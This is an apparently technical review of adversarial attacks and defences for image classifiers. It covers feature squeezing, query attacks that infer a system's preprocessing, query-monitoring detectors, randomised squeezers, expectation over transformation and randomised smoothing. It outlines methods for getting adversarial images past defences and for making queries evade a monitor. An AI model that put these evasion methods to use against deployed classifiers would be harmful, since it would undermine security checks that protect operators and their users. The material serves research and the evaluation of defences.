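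Neither defence helped much. On CIFAR-10, Feature Distillation gained 13.8 points against the attacker with all the training images, but otherwise did no better than an ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST it did worse than an undefended network. ComDefend made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and added an average of 8.84 points on Fashion-MNIST. Mahmood and colleagues think any single image transformation is unlikely to provide a large improvement. Their strongest attacker used far more queries than Papernot and colleagues did, because it started from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and repeatedly doubled the collection.

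### When the system rejects some inputs

When the detector of Xu and colleagues accepts an image, it returns the model's answer for the original, unsqueezed version. A surrogate trained only on these labels would mostly imitate the unsqueezed model, so attacks on it would again be static. An attacker would have to learn about the squeezer from the inputs that the detector rejects.

An attacker learns from a rejection that the detection score was above the threshold. With ordinary images, of which the detector flags, say, 5%, each accept-or-reject answer carries only 0.29 bits on average. An attacker who chooses inputs that are equally likely to pass or fail gains a full bit each time.

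Two of the nine defences Mahmood and colleagues tested can reject inputs, and these gave the best results on CIFAR-10. BUZz, which requires several differently transformed classifiers to agree, raised accuracy by 66.7 points against one untargeted attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 17 points. The Odds are Odd, which tests how the network's outputs respond to noise, raised accuracy against the same attack by 31.9 points. The other seven defences added less than 25 points against every attack.

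The researchers suggest that rejections helped the defence by reducing the surrogate's training data, since they had discarded every rejected input. The surrogate had no class for "rejected", and adding one would have required changing the attack to avoid that class. They left open whether using the rejections would make the attack stronger. The measured protection therefore applies to an attacker who discards the rejections, which are the most informative answers about the detector.

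No published study appears to have trained a surrogate on the answers of the complete feature-squeezing detector, whether or not those answers included its rejections. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, define a formal game in which an attacker can query a defended classifier, but they tested squeezing against attackers who already had the underlying model. In the closest test, by Rosenberg and colleagues on sequences of function calls, the surrogate attacker got past squeezing more often than a static attacker, who had the model but did not know about the squeezer. Results for static attackers can therefore overstate protection against surrogates.

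### Finding a cut-off in eight answers

An attacker can also use queries to identify the squeezer. In the simplest case, a system rounds a single pixel to black or white at an unknown cut-off and reveals the result. The cut-off, the lowest level that becomes white, could be any of the 256 levels from 0 to 255. Each well-chosen query halves the possibilities, so eight queries are enough to find it, because $2^8 = 256$.

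If the cut-off is 90, the search goes like this:

| Query | Level sent | Answer | Remaining possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | white | 0–127 |
| 2 | 63 | black | 64–127 |
| 3 | 95 | white | 64–95 |
| 4 | 79 | black | 80–95 |
| 5 | 87 | black | 88–95 |
| 6 | 91 | white | 88–91 |
| 7 | 89 | black | 90–91 |
| 8 | 90 | white | 90 |

If the defender uses standard settings, the attacker has even less to find out. The attacker can identify which of the seven bit depths is in use from three ideal yes-or-no answers, and which of the 40 combinations of standard squeezers from six.

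A real classifier returns only the class of the whole image, and moving one pixel across a cut-off hardly ever changes that class. Most queries would therefore reveal nothing. With a median filter, the effect of changing a pixel also depends on the neighbouring pixels.

If random noise makes each answer wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all eight are right is only 43%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 93%, but takes 40 queries. Repetition works only if the system draws new noise for each query.

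### Finding the preprocessing of a real classifier

Sitawarin and colleagues solved the problem of unchanging answers by first looking for a pair of images on the boundary between two classes. The images differ by one brightness level in a single pixel value, but the system labels them differently. Almost any small disturbance is likely to push both images to the same side of the boundary.

Finding such a pair also works by halving. The attacker starts with two images that have different labels and makes a mixture with about half of its pixels from each. The mixture replaces whichever original has the same label, so the two images now differ in about half as many places. The attacker repeats this until only one pixel value differs, then halves the difference in brightness until it is one level. The search takes about 40 queries.

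The attacker can now test a guess about the preprocessing, which is whatever the system does to an image before classifying it. To test for 4-bit rounding, the attacker changes both images in ways that such rounding would erase, such as moving a pixel from level 105 to level 98. If the guess is right, the model receives the same inputs as before, so both labels must stay the same. If the guess is wrong, some changes will probably reach the model, and at least one label is likely to change.

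One pair of labels could stay unchanged by luck. If a wrong guess has a 50% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, its chance of passing seven in a row is 0.8%, below the 1% limit that Sitawarin and colleagues used. Most wrong guesses would fail well before the seventh test.

They tried the method on image classifiers that other people had published on the Hugging Face platform, sampling ten models for each experiment.

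| What the attacker had to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Resizing, common sizes only | 49 |
| Amount cropped from the edges | 52 |
| JPEG quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |

They did not report a count for bit depth. It should be low because there are only seven possibilities, but a guess that is too fine is hard to rule out. If the attacker guesses 6 bits and the system rounds to 4, the system will still erase most changes that 6-bit rounding would erase. The attacker would therefore have to look for the coarsest rounding that passes the test.

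The method assumes that the system classifies only the preprocessed image. It would not work directly on the detector of Xu and colleagues, which also runs the model on the original image. An attacker could probably find two almost identical images, one that the detector accepts and one that it rejects. But changes that the squeezer erases would still affect the prediction for the original image, and therefore the detection score, so the detector's answer could change even if the attacker had guessed the squeezer correctly.

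### What knowing the preprocessing is worth

Sitawarin and colleagues then measured how much this knowledge helps a decision-based attack, which needs only the system's final answers and no surrogate. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an early example, the Boundary Attack. It starts with a heavily altered image that the system misclassifies, then gradually reduces the perturbation while keeping the image misclassified.

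Later versions estimate a gradient from the answers. The attacker adds many small random changes $u_b$, each scaled by $\alpha$, to the current image $x$ and records an answer $\phi$ for each, which is 1 if the attack still succeeds and −1 if it does not. The average

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi\big(Q(x+\alpha u_b)\big)\,u_b$$

points roughly towards the wrong class, where $B$ is the number of queries and $Q$ is the preprocessing. But $Q$ may erase much of a random change, so the formula gives weight to movements that never reached the model. An attacker who knows $Q$ can replace each $u_b$ with the direction of the change that survives, $Q(x+\alpha u_b) - Q(x)$. To convert the result back to the original image, the attacker uses a smooth approximation of the rounding, much as in BPDA.

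The table shows the average L2 distance of the perturbations on ImageNet after 5,000 queries per image. A smaller distance means a better attack. The untargeted attack was HopSkipJump and the targeted one was QEBA. Both estimate gradients in this way.

| Preprocessing | Untargeted, unaware | Untargeted, aware | Targeted, unaware | Targeted, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
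| Cropping | 4.2 | 3.7 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| 4-bit rounding | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |

For untargeted attacks on 4-bit rounding, an attacker who knew about the squeezer reduced the average distance from 9.7 to 3.1. If the change is spread evenly over the image, each value shifts by about two brightness levels instead of more than six. The informed attacker needed a slightly smaller perturbation than without rounding, perhaps because rounding enlarges some small changes. Rounding remained partly effective against targeted attacks, increasing the distance by about 50%.

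These figures compare distances at a fixed number of queries, so they do not show how many queries an attacker saves by knowing the preprocessing. Extra queries may not make up for lacking that knowledge. In tests of the targeted attack on resizing and JPEG compression, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware attack never reached the distance that the aware one achieved. Using 70 queries to identify the JPEG quality therefore helped more than thousands of additional attack queries. The attacker also has to identify the preprocessing only once, and can then use that knowledge for every image.

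### Hiding answers and watching queries

A defender can try to make the model's answers less useful, most obviously by returning a label without probabilities. This gives an attacker less information per query, but Papernot and colleagues used only labels, as do decision-based attacks.

Withholding probabilities may be more useful in a feature-squeezing detector. An attacker who knows the squeezer can apply it to an image, submit both versions and compare the two sets of probabilities. If the system accepts both, the attacker can calculate the detection score without access to the model itself. With labels alone, the attacker learns only whether the two labels match. That is too crude for the MNIST detector, whose threshold is 0.0029, so the attacker would have to rely on whether the system accepts the altered image.

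Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places can change each one by up to 0.005, so a score calculated from ten classes can be off by as much as 0.1. This error hides the information an attacker needs to stay below the MNIST threshold, but it hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where the threshold is 1.1402. Rounding also doesn't stop attacks that use only labels.

Limiting the number of queries hinders decision-based attackers much more than attackers who use a surrogate. The decision-based attacks in the table used 5,000 queries per image. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train a surrogate and then made 10,000 adversarial images with it, which is less than one query for every ten images. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account, a decision-based attacker would need five accounts for each image, while a surrogate attacker could prepare any number of images with one account. Papernot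 and colleagues point out that several users working together could share the queries.

A defender can look for series of similar queries instead of counting them. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a monitor that stores a compact fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm when a new fingerprint closely matches an earlier one. This works because decision-based attackers have to send many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. The paper reports that the monitor detected such attacks after two to six queries, although the attacks typically needed thousands to succeed. Using several accounts need not help the attacker, because the monitor can compare queries from different users. The monitor should also work against attackers trying to identify the preprocessing, because they too rely on images that differ very little.

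An attacker who knows about the monitor can make the queries less alike, but will then learn less about any one boundary. The attacker can instead use a surrogate model. If the surrogate is trained without querying the target, the monitor has nothing to detect until the final attack. Training it on queries with varied, ordinary-looking images may also produce too few close matches to stand out. *Blacklight* treats surrogate attacks as a separate problem and suggests adversarial training against them.

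The operator could also hide rejections by returning the model's usual answer and recording the alarm privately. The attacker would not be able to tell which images had set off the alarm, but the adversarial images would get through. This approach makes sense only where someone can act on the alarm before the wrong answer causes harm, for example by blocking an account or reversing a decision.

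## Random and secret squeezers

A defender who expects attackers to learn how the squeezer works can keep changing it. Xu and colleagues suggested choosing its settings at random. An attacker may then know the method, and even the distribution of the settings, but not the values drawn for a particular input. Those values serve as a cryptographic key, which is the only part of a system that should need to be secret under Kerckhoffs's principle.

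### One secret or a fresh draw

The defender can draw a squeezer's random settings once and keep them, or draw new ones for every input. Suppose a system draws a cut-off of 0.47 at installation and keeps it. The same rule then applies to every query, so each answer helps an attacker narrow down the cut-off, and query attacks on fixed preprocessing often need fewer than a hundred answers. After that, the secret cut-off no longer protects the system until the defender replaces it.

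If the system makes a fresh random draw for each query, the attacker learns from a query about a value that the system has already discarded. Many queries reveal the distribution, but careful evaluators assume that the attacker already knows it. The draws have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess the generator's seed can predict the squeezing rule.

Fresh draws also let an attacker retry. An image that fails against a fixed squeezer will fail every time, but if an image gets past 17% of random draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 84% chance of at least one success. The defender could compute each draw from the image and a secret key, so that the same file always gets the same draw, but the attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel by one level.

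### A random cut-off for handwritten digits

Xu and colleagues tested a random cut-off in their MNIST detector against the adaptive attack they had adapted from He and colleagues. The 1-bit squeezer, which normally rounds at 0.5, drew its cut-off from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. They then gave the attacker a simple countermeasure, searching for images that work at all three cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows the attack's success rates, with those for the random cut-off averaged over ten runs.

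| Goal | Fixed cut-off | Random cut-off | Random cut-off, attacker targets three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The first drop occurs because an attacker who knows that the cut-off is 0.5 can stop at 0.51, where the random rule turns a pixel white only 56% of the time. At 0.65, it does so 99% of the time.

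The countermeasure works because the draws vary little, with about 89% falling between 0.4 and 0.6. If the system draws one cut-off per image and the attacker keeps every pixel out of that range, all of these draws produce the same rounded image, and the squeezer behaves like a fixed one. This requires larger changes to the image. The average L2 distance of the successful images rose from 2.80 to 3.63 when any wrong class would do, from 4.14 to 5.48 when the target was the next class, and from 4.67 to 5.76 when it was the least likely class. Xu and colleagues describe many of the resulting images as unrecognisable.

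In the bottom row, the attacker succeeded more often against three cut-offs at once (28.5%) than against the fixed cut-off (24%), even though fooling all three should be harder than fooling one of them. The original search must have missed images that would have fooled the fixed cut-off, so these rates, like the earlier ones, reflect the quality of the search more than how many digits are safe.

Xu and colleagues also proposed a separate random cut-off for each pixel, and median filters over random regions, but reported no tests of either. Separate cut-offs would be somewhat harder for an attacker to plan for. If the attacker raised 50 black pixels to just above 0.6, two or three of them would fall back to black on each draw, and which ones would vary. The attacker could allow for this by raising a few extra pixels.

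### Adding noise before squeezing

In *Mix'n'Squeeze*, Sharad, Marson and colleagues at NEC Laboratories Europe (2018) extended the idea by adding random noise to the image before squeezing it. They left the squeezers unchanged. For each input, the system draws a new key and uses it to generate a random number between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ for each pixel value. It adds these numbers, clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, squeezes the image and classifies it. The system does not compare predictions, so the experiments test squeezing as a filter and do not test the detector.

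The table gives some of the results against static attackers, for the same eleven attacks and the same models as in the original experiments. The noise level is $\delta$.

| Dataset and squeezer | Noise level | Attacked images, without noise | Attacked images, with noise | Legitimate images, without noise | Legitimate images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-bit | 0.2 | 62.70% | 60.98% | 99.33% | 99.31% |
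| CIFAR-10, 5-bit | 0.05 | 20.55% | 49.19% | 94.55% | 85.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 0.05 | 44.82% | 48.92% | 93.11% | 81.27% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 0.05 | 53.00% | 60.58% | 91.18% | 90.90% |
| ImageNet, 5-bit | 0.1 | 30.56% | 67.97% | 69.40% | 63.00% |
| ImageNet, 4-bit | 0.1 | 52.11% | 67.88% | 68.00% | 61.00% |
| ImageNet, median 2×2 | 0.1 | 68.11% | 66.46% | 65.40% | 57.00% |

(Accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs can exceed accuracy on legitimate ones because every attack started from a photograph that the model had classified correctly.)

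The noise has little effect on MNIST, because a shift of at most 0.2 can flip only pixels between 0.3 and 0.7, and digits have few of those. On colour photographs, the noise makes rounding much more effective against static attacks but lowers accuracy on legitimate images by up to 12 percentage points. With noise, accuracy on attacked images is almost the same whether pixels are rounded to 4 bits or 5, so the rounding itself seems to contribute little. In the final version of the study, noise alone did about as well on ImageNet as noise followed by rounding. This fits the earlier evidence that rounding on photographs works largely by disturbing fragile perturbations, which random noise does too.

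#### A demanding definition of success

The main claim of *Mix'n'Squeeze* was that noise makes an attacker's success unpredictable. Sharad and colleagues measured this with a game in which the attacker knows the classifier, tries out as many images as needed, and then submits $N$ different images. In the version they used for their results, the attacker wins only if the classifier gets all $N$ wrong. If image $i$ fools a fraction $\hat p_i$ of the draws, the chance of winning is the product

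$$\hat p_1 \times \hat p_2 \times \cdots \times \hat p_N .$$

The example applies a 2×2 median filter to MNIST images produced by the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, with $N = 25$. Without noise, the attacker was certain to succeed. With noise levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the chance of success fell to 0.55, 0.10 and 0.05.

These numbers make the defence look much stronger than it is. A product of 25 probabilities equals 0.05 when their geometric mean is about 0.89, so even at the highest noise level, the attacker's best 25 images each still worked about 89% of the time on average. At a noise level of 0.2, the figure was about 98%. The paper compares this to a system that limits password attempts, but an attacker with 25 attempts needs only one to work, and here one almost certainly would. Sharad and colleagues acknowledge that a single error is a breach in some applications.

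#### From "secure" to "cannot deter"

The abstract of *Mix'n'Squeeze* called the defence "secure against adaptive whitebox adversaries". Sharad and colleagues supported this claim with two tests. In the first, they ran the attack of He and colleagues on 100 MNIST digits. Adding noise raised accuracy on the attacked digits from 1% to 96.05% for 1-bit rounding and from 0% to 70.20% for the 2×2 median filter. But He and colleagues had written that attack for fixed squeezers. In the second test, Sharad and colleagues used images that another group had designed to stay adversarial when rotated, and the noise defeated these as well. Images that survive rotation need not survive noise, however, and Sharad and colleagues concede that the technique for making them was not meant for squeezers without usable gradients.

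The group later rewrote the study as *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, published at the ASIA CCS conference in 2020. This version sorts attackers into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and compares the squeezing defence with other randomised ones. It still finds that noise helps against black-box and grey-box attackers. But it reports that all three defences it tested fail against a white-box attacker, who has all the classifier's parameters and full knowledge of the defence. The mechanism had barely changed, but the attacks were stronger, and the group reversed its conclusion about adaptive attackers.

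### Averaging over the draws

An attacker who cannot predict the draw can look for an image that works for most draws. The standard method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker simulates $m$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_m$, which is possible because the distribution is public, and follows the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{x'}\, J\big(g(Q_{r_j}(x')), y\big),$$

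where $Q_r$ is the squeezer with draw $r$. If the squeezer rounds, the attacker also needs a smooth replacement for it, as in BPDA.

This works even on a model that classifies the original image correctly under every draw, because the attacker can submit a different image. In the FGSM example, changes of 0.004 per feature, all in the harmful direction, shifted the weighted sum by about 6. Random noise of up to 0.1 per feature, the level that Sharad and colleagues used on ImageNet, is 25 times larger at its maximum, but it typically shifts the sum by only about 0.2 because the random changes mostly cancel out. The noise therefore leaves the model accurate and hardly interferes with the attack.

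Noise can even help an attacker against rounding. The one-pixel model from earlier answers A below 0.45 and B above it. With 4-bit rounding and no noise, pixels at 0.42 and 0.43 both round to 0.400, so the attacker sees no difference between them. If the defender adds random noise of up to 1/30, half the width of a cell, before rounding, the pixel at 0.42 rounds up to 0.467 in 30% of draws, and the pixel at 0.43 in 45%. The average rounded value now equals the original value, so an attacker who averages over draws can tell which direction to change the pixel. Audio and image engineers add noise before rounding for the same purpose, and call it dithering. The noise also makes the defender's model misclassify the unaltered pixel at 0.42 in 30% of draws.

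An attacker who can only query the system needs about 80 answers at each brightness to tell 30% from 45% with reasonable confidence, whereas a system without noise gives a definite answer to each query. In slides for a talk on such defences, Gao concedes that the defences still make black-box attacks harder.

Attackers who have the model often don't need to average gradients over random draws. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), tested a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. They gave the attacker 50 gradient computations per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Ten PGD steps with five draws each fooled the model on all 1,000 ImageNet images they tried, and so did 50 steps with one draw each. In targeted attacks, both methods succeeded 99.0% of the time.

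Gao and colleagues then repeated published attacks on five randomised defences with the averaging switched off, using smaller steps or a different number of them. The attacks' success rates ranged from 96.1% to 100%. The original attack on a defence that resizes and pads images at random used 30,000 gradient computations per image, but 200 were enough. They explain that an attack with many small steps already averages over draws, since each step uses a new one. They don't recommend dropping EOT from evaluations, because it helps when a defence is random enough.

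Making a defence more random has so far delayed attackers more than it has stopped them. BaRT combines 25 kinds of transformation, each with random settings. Gao and colleagues report that nobody broke it for three years. It failed again in *DRIFT*'s 2025 tests.

### The conflict with accuracy

Gao and colleagues also give a general reason for doubting random preprocessing, which they summarise for non-specialists in a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022). A defender wants the model to give the same answer whatever the random draw, since otherwise it makes mistakes on legitimate inputs. But if the answer never depends on the draw, the system behaves as it would without the random step, and an attack on the undefended model works unchanged.

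Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier checks whether the number is positive. The defence adds a random amount to it, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. This lowers accuracy, so the defender moves the classifier's boundary by 1 to match, then takes a majority vote over many draws. The paper gives formulas for each stage. The table shows their values when the random amounts have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can change the input by at most 0.5.

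| System | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random amount added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Boundary moved to match | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The paper measures robustness as in the last column, counting only inputs that the system classifies correctly before the attack. By that measure, the random step helps at first, but each step that restores accuracy removes some of the gain until none is left. Gao and colleagues prove that this must happen in their setting. They found the same tendency in experiments on photographs, where fine-tuning a model on randomly transformed images made the defence less effective.

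The defence looks worse in the third column than it does in the paper. In this example, the random step also lowers accuracy under attack, from 69.1% to 60.9%. The share of surviving answers rises only because the noise has already spoiled many of the answers that an attacker could have changed. Measuring robustness without counting the initial mistakes can therefore make a harmful defence look useful. The example is very simple, and a real network could behave differently.

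In his slides, Gao concludes that random preprocessing is not promising. He suggests a research direction that has not yet been tested as a defence, which is to use randomness to give the attacker separate problems whose solutions do not transfer, for example by choosing among models that fail on different inputs.

### Random rounding with a guarantee

Randomness can also support a proof. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) presents a random squeezer designed to resist attackers who know everything except the outcome of its random choices. The squeezer picks some pixels at random, adds noise to their colours and selects a few well-separated ones as a palette. It then adds Gaussian noise to every pixel in the image, replaces each with the nearest palette colour, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no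 retraining.

Because of the noise, an image $x$ leads to a whole distribution of squeezed images, and an altered image $x'$ leads to another. If the two distributions are nearly the same, the classifier has to treat them nearly the same, however cleverly the attacker chose $x'$. Zhang and Liang measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Let the margin be the probability that the classifier gives the correct label minus the probability of the most common wrong one. Then

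$$\text{margin}(x') \;\geq\; \text{margin}(x) - \sqrt{2D} .$$

So if $D$ is less than half the square of the original margin, the correct label stays the most likely one, and a majority vote over enough draws will find it. (The condition printed in the paper's second proposition has the inequality reversed, but the text before it has it this way round.) The defender can't compute $D$ for every possible attack, but can compute an upper limit on it. For an L∞ budget of $\epsilon$, the limit has two parts:

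$$D \;\leq\; \frac{s\,q\,\epsilon^2}{2\tau^2} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\text{largest divergence the attacker can cause at pixel } i\big).$$

The first part covers attempts to influence the palette. Here $s$ is the number of sampled pixels, $q$ the number of colour channels and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the noise added to them. The second part adds up the effects on the $n$ individual pixels, averaged over palettes.

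A 784-pixel greyscale image of a digit shows why the rounding matters. With only Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, each pixel adds $\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2$ to $D$. If $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1, each pixel adds 0.5, and $D$ is 392. The proof fails because the margin is at most 1, which means $D$ has to be below 0.5. Meeting that limit would take noise with a standard deviation above 2.8, nearly three times the whole range from black to white.

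If the noisy pixels are then rounded to a fixed palette of black and white, a black pixel becomes white with a probability of about 0.0000003, or about 0.00003 if the attacker raises the pixel's value to 0.1. The pixel's contribution to the total falls from 0.5 to 0.00003. A digit with only black and white pixels would have a total of 0.024, and the guarantee would hold whenever the margin is above 0.22.

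Grey pixels are the weak point, as they are for a fixed squeezer. A pixel at exactly 0.5 contributes 0.31, so two of them would be enough to break the guarantee. But with a budget of 0.01, the same pixel contributes only 0.003. Noise therefore handles small changes to grey pixels better than fixed rounding, under which the tiniest change can flip a pixel on the cut-off with certainty. The fixed squeezer is better for pure black and white pixels, because it erases any change below 0.5.

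On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, Zhang and Liang measured 94.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 12.0% for the same type of network without the defence. The attack used PGD on a smooth version of the squeezer and averaged over draws. The proof's guaranteed accuracy was lower than the measured accuracy but always above the undefended network's accuracy under attack. Unlike Chen and colleagues' certificates for fixed rounding, this proof does not require listing every image the attacker can reach.

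On ImageNet, they report three to five times the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under PGD. This result needs more caution because it was measured against only one attack and, as Chen and colleagues observe, pixel discretisation tends to fail on such photographs under strong white-box attacks. A thesis, *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized discretization*, also rounds images at random to a small set of points and makes no assumption about the classifier.

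### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing drops the rounding and keeps the noise and the vote. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that this label cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 distance below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, $R$ is 0.58. Zhang and Liang's inequality, applied to the same noise without rounding, would guarantee a distance of only about 0.25.

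Both guarantees hold even if an attacker knows the method, the model and the noise level, and can run the same calculation. But the random draws must be independent of the input, so the attacker must not be able to predict them before choosing the image.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation because the system can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling. At this noise level, even if all 100 noisy copies get the same label, the system can guarantee a distance of at most 0.37 with 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 copies the limit is 0.62, and with 100,000 it is 0.95. The feature-squeezing detector runs the model only four times.

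The guaranteed distances are also small for large images. A distance of 0.58, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, changes each value by less than half a brightness level. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 4/255 can reach a distance of about 6, ten times as far. More noise extends the guarantee in proportion, but only if the model still recognises the noisy images, which is hard to achieve. Sharad and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained on noisy images, and it lost more than nine points of accuracy when they applied slight noise with 5-bit rounding. For this reason, defenders who use smoothing normally train the network on noisy images.
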